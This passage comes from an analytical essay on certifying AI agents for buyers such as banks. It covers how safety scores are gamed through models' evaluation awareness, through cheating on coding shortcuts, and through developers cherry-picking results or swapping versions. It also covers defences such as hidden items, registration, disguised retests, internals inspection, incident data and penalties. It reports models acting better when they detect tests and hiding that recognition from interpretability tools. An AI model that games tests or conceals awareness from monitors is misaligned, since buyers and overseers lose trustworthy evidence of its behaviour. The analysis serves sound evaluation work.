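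The evidence that models behave better when told they are being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison with and without the extra line covers a single task.

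Anthropic's own figures support this. According to cheema, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures don't show whether this made the choices better or worse.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but success rates rose substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. An agent might, for instance, mistake a test of whether it heeds warnings for a test of persistence. This suggests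 that writing scenarios that hint at the right answer is another way to raise a score.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work on models with downloadable weights in which adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" changed the answers little or not at all. So not every score is necessarily too high. But buyers can't tell how far off a particular score is, and the error may differ between the models a bank is comparing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

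An evaluator can't tell how often a model recognizes a test just by counting how often it mentions being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests that the model mentioned unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A buyer who saw only the unprompted figures would conclude that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

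Some developers have declined to use scores they didn't trust. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and murder, because the model so often said that it recognised them (quoted in Willison, 2025). The decision was to Anthropic's credit, but it would have been harder if a large contract had depended on the score.

### What each defence blocks

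| Defence | What it makes harder | Main cost | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, rotating items | Training on the test | Writing new items | Training on similar items; test awareness |
| Registering every test run | Reporting only the best result | Less privacy for unreleased models | Practice runs inside the company |
| Surprise retests of the product | Selling a different version | Repeated testing, often in disguise | A model that recognises the retest |
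| Examining model internals | Hidden test awareness | Access to secrets; rare expertise | Awareness that the tools miss |
| Incident data | All forms of gaming, eventually | Delay and reporting | Harm that nobody notices |
| Penalties | Deliberate gaming | Investigation and legal disputes | Gaming that nobody intended |

A hidden question stops being useful for comparing good models once they can all answer it. Esposito and Zhang expect replacements to cost more as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write them. Using data from micro1, a firm that supplies experts for this work, they report that people doing the hardest and scarcest work earn 35–50% more per hour than in their main jobs. Writing overdraft conversations doesn't require that sort of expertise, though making them so realistic that a model can't distinguish them from real ones may require it.

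Questions also stop being secret when an evaluator sends them to a model running on the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who host their own models can collect every prompt the Arena sends them. To keep items secret, an evaluator would have to use each one only once or get a binding promise that the developer won't keep it. Even then, the test may not be relevant. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, private items narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, where the hidden weighting gave credit for the wrong abilities. Esposito and Zhang would keep the items secret but publish the procedures, which would at least let outsiders criticise what a test covers.

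Registering test attempts takes comparatively little effort. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. But a developer can still run a public test on its own computers a hundred times before registering one attempt. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen variant again on new items. On average, the 3 points it gained by luck will disappear, because the second result did not affect which variant was chosen.

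Retesting the product on sale can catch a vendor that switches versions, provided the vendor doesn't know the test date. If a vendor runs the cheaper version half the time, one retest on a random day has a 50% chance of catching it and four have a 94% chance, assuming the test can distinguish the versions. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also suggests retesting after significant changes such as new tools or specialised training. Unlike those retests, random ones don't rely on the vendor to report the change.

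Testers would do best to pose as ordinary customers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so a certifier would need staged tests for rare situations and disguised tests for common ones. A bank could supply real customer conversations for comparison, if privacy allowed.

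Examining a model's internals should be the direct way to address test awareness, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says evaluators currently lack the access and time for rigorous tests. Secrecy is one obstacle, but an outsider could inspect the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, as Apollo Research proposes for training runs.

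Current tools may not be able to detect reliably when a model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning, so that they could see which tests it had recognised. They then tried three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, including simple classifiers and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues.

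*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found earlier that a classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in six models. The newer result is compatible with this because sorting prompts by type is easier than telling whether a model noticed that a particular prompt was a test. The newer experiment covers one mid-sized model, and better tools may succeed, but a certifier couldn't yet assure a buyer, from examining a model's internals, that the model hadn't noticed it was being tested.

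Data on incidents after release avoid the problem because they come from real use rather than tests. A certifier can also use them to check its scores. If agents that scored 95 cause as much trouble as agents that scored 80, the score doesn't help buyers choose between them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where reporting is mandatory, and with medicines, whose side effects regulators track after sale. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Even a good channel would receive few reports of harms that customers don't notice, such as never learning that a cheaper loan existed.

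Penalties make gaming more expensive. In the example at the start, the developer makes $40,000 from gaming after paying for it. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $400,000 to make gaming unprofitable on average. A penalty that requires proof of intent would not apply if the model learned to recognise tests by itself. A contract could instead cut the vendor's payment whenever the model's behaviour in use falls too far below its certified score, whatever the reason. The vendor would then have a reason to measure the gap itself, as OpenAI has started to do.

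Together, these measures could make it quite risky for developers to cherry-pick results or sell a different version from the one tested. They do much less to stop developers from training on similar scenarios, which is hard to separate from legitimate work, or from influencing which values get tested. Scores remain most vulnerable to test awareness, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls the blind spot of any behavioural test. Evaluators can't solve this problem by writing better rules for developers.

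### Whether a score that can be gamed is still useful

Defenders of certification can argue that a score can still screen out weak agents even if it overstates the quality of those that pass. The model partly supports this. With the costs used earlier, the cheapest way to raise a score by T points is to get one fifth of them from real quality and four fifths from gaming, at a total cost of $500T². If a certificate is worth $100,000 to a vendor, the vendor will spend up to that much to pass, which buys about 14 points. A pass mark of 85 therefore excludes every agent that starts below about 71, including the agents at 40 and 50. The weakest agents that pass have a real quality of about 74, so the certificate overstates their quality by about 11 points.

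Weaker agents can pass as the certificate becomes more valuable. If large buyers start to insist on it and its value rises to $400,000, a vendor can afford to raise an agent's score by 28 points. An agent that started at 57 can then pass with a real quality of about 62. Buyers could raise the pass mark, or the certifier could spend some of its larger income on making gaming more expensive.

The reply is persuasive for common faults in ordinary products. A vendor whose agent invents refund rules in every tenth conversation would probably find it cheaper to fix the agent than to fool a hidden, changing test, and a bank is better off without vendors that can do neither. The reply is much less persuasive for a capable model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test, because gaming then takes no effort from its developer. An agent with a real quality of 60 that gains 25 points from test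 awareness would score 85 and pass alongside honest agents. Larger models tend to be better at recognising tests, so certification might exclude clumsy agents while admitting some that are more skilled at misleading customers.

Even a gamed score helps the bank somewhat if it uses the certificate to reject the worst agents and still runs its own overdraft conversations on the rest. But if it cancels those conversations to save $15,000, it may be less likely to catch a dishonest agent than it was before certificates existed.
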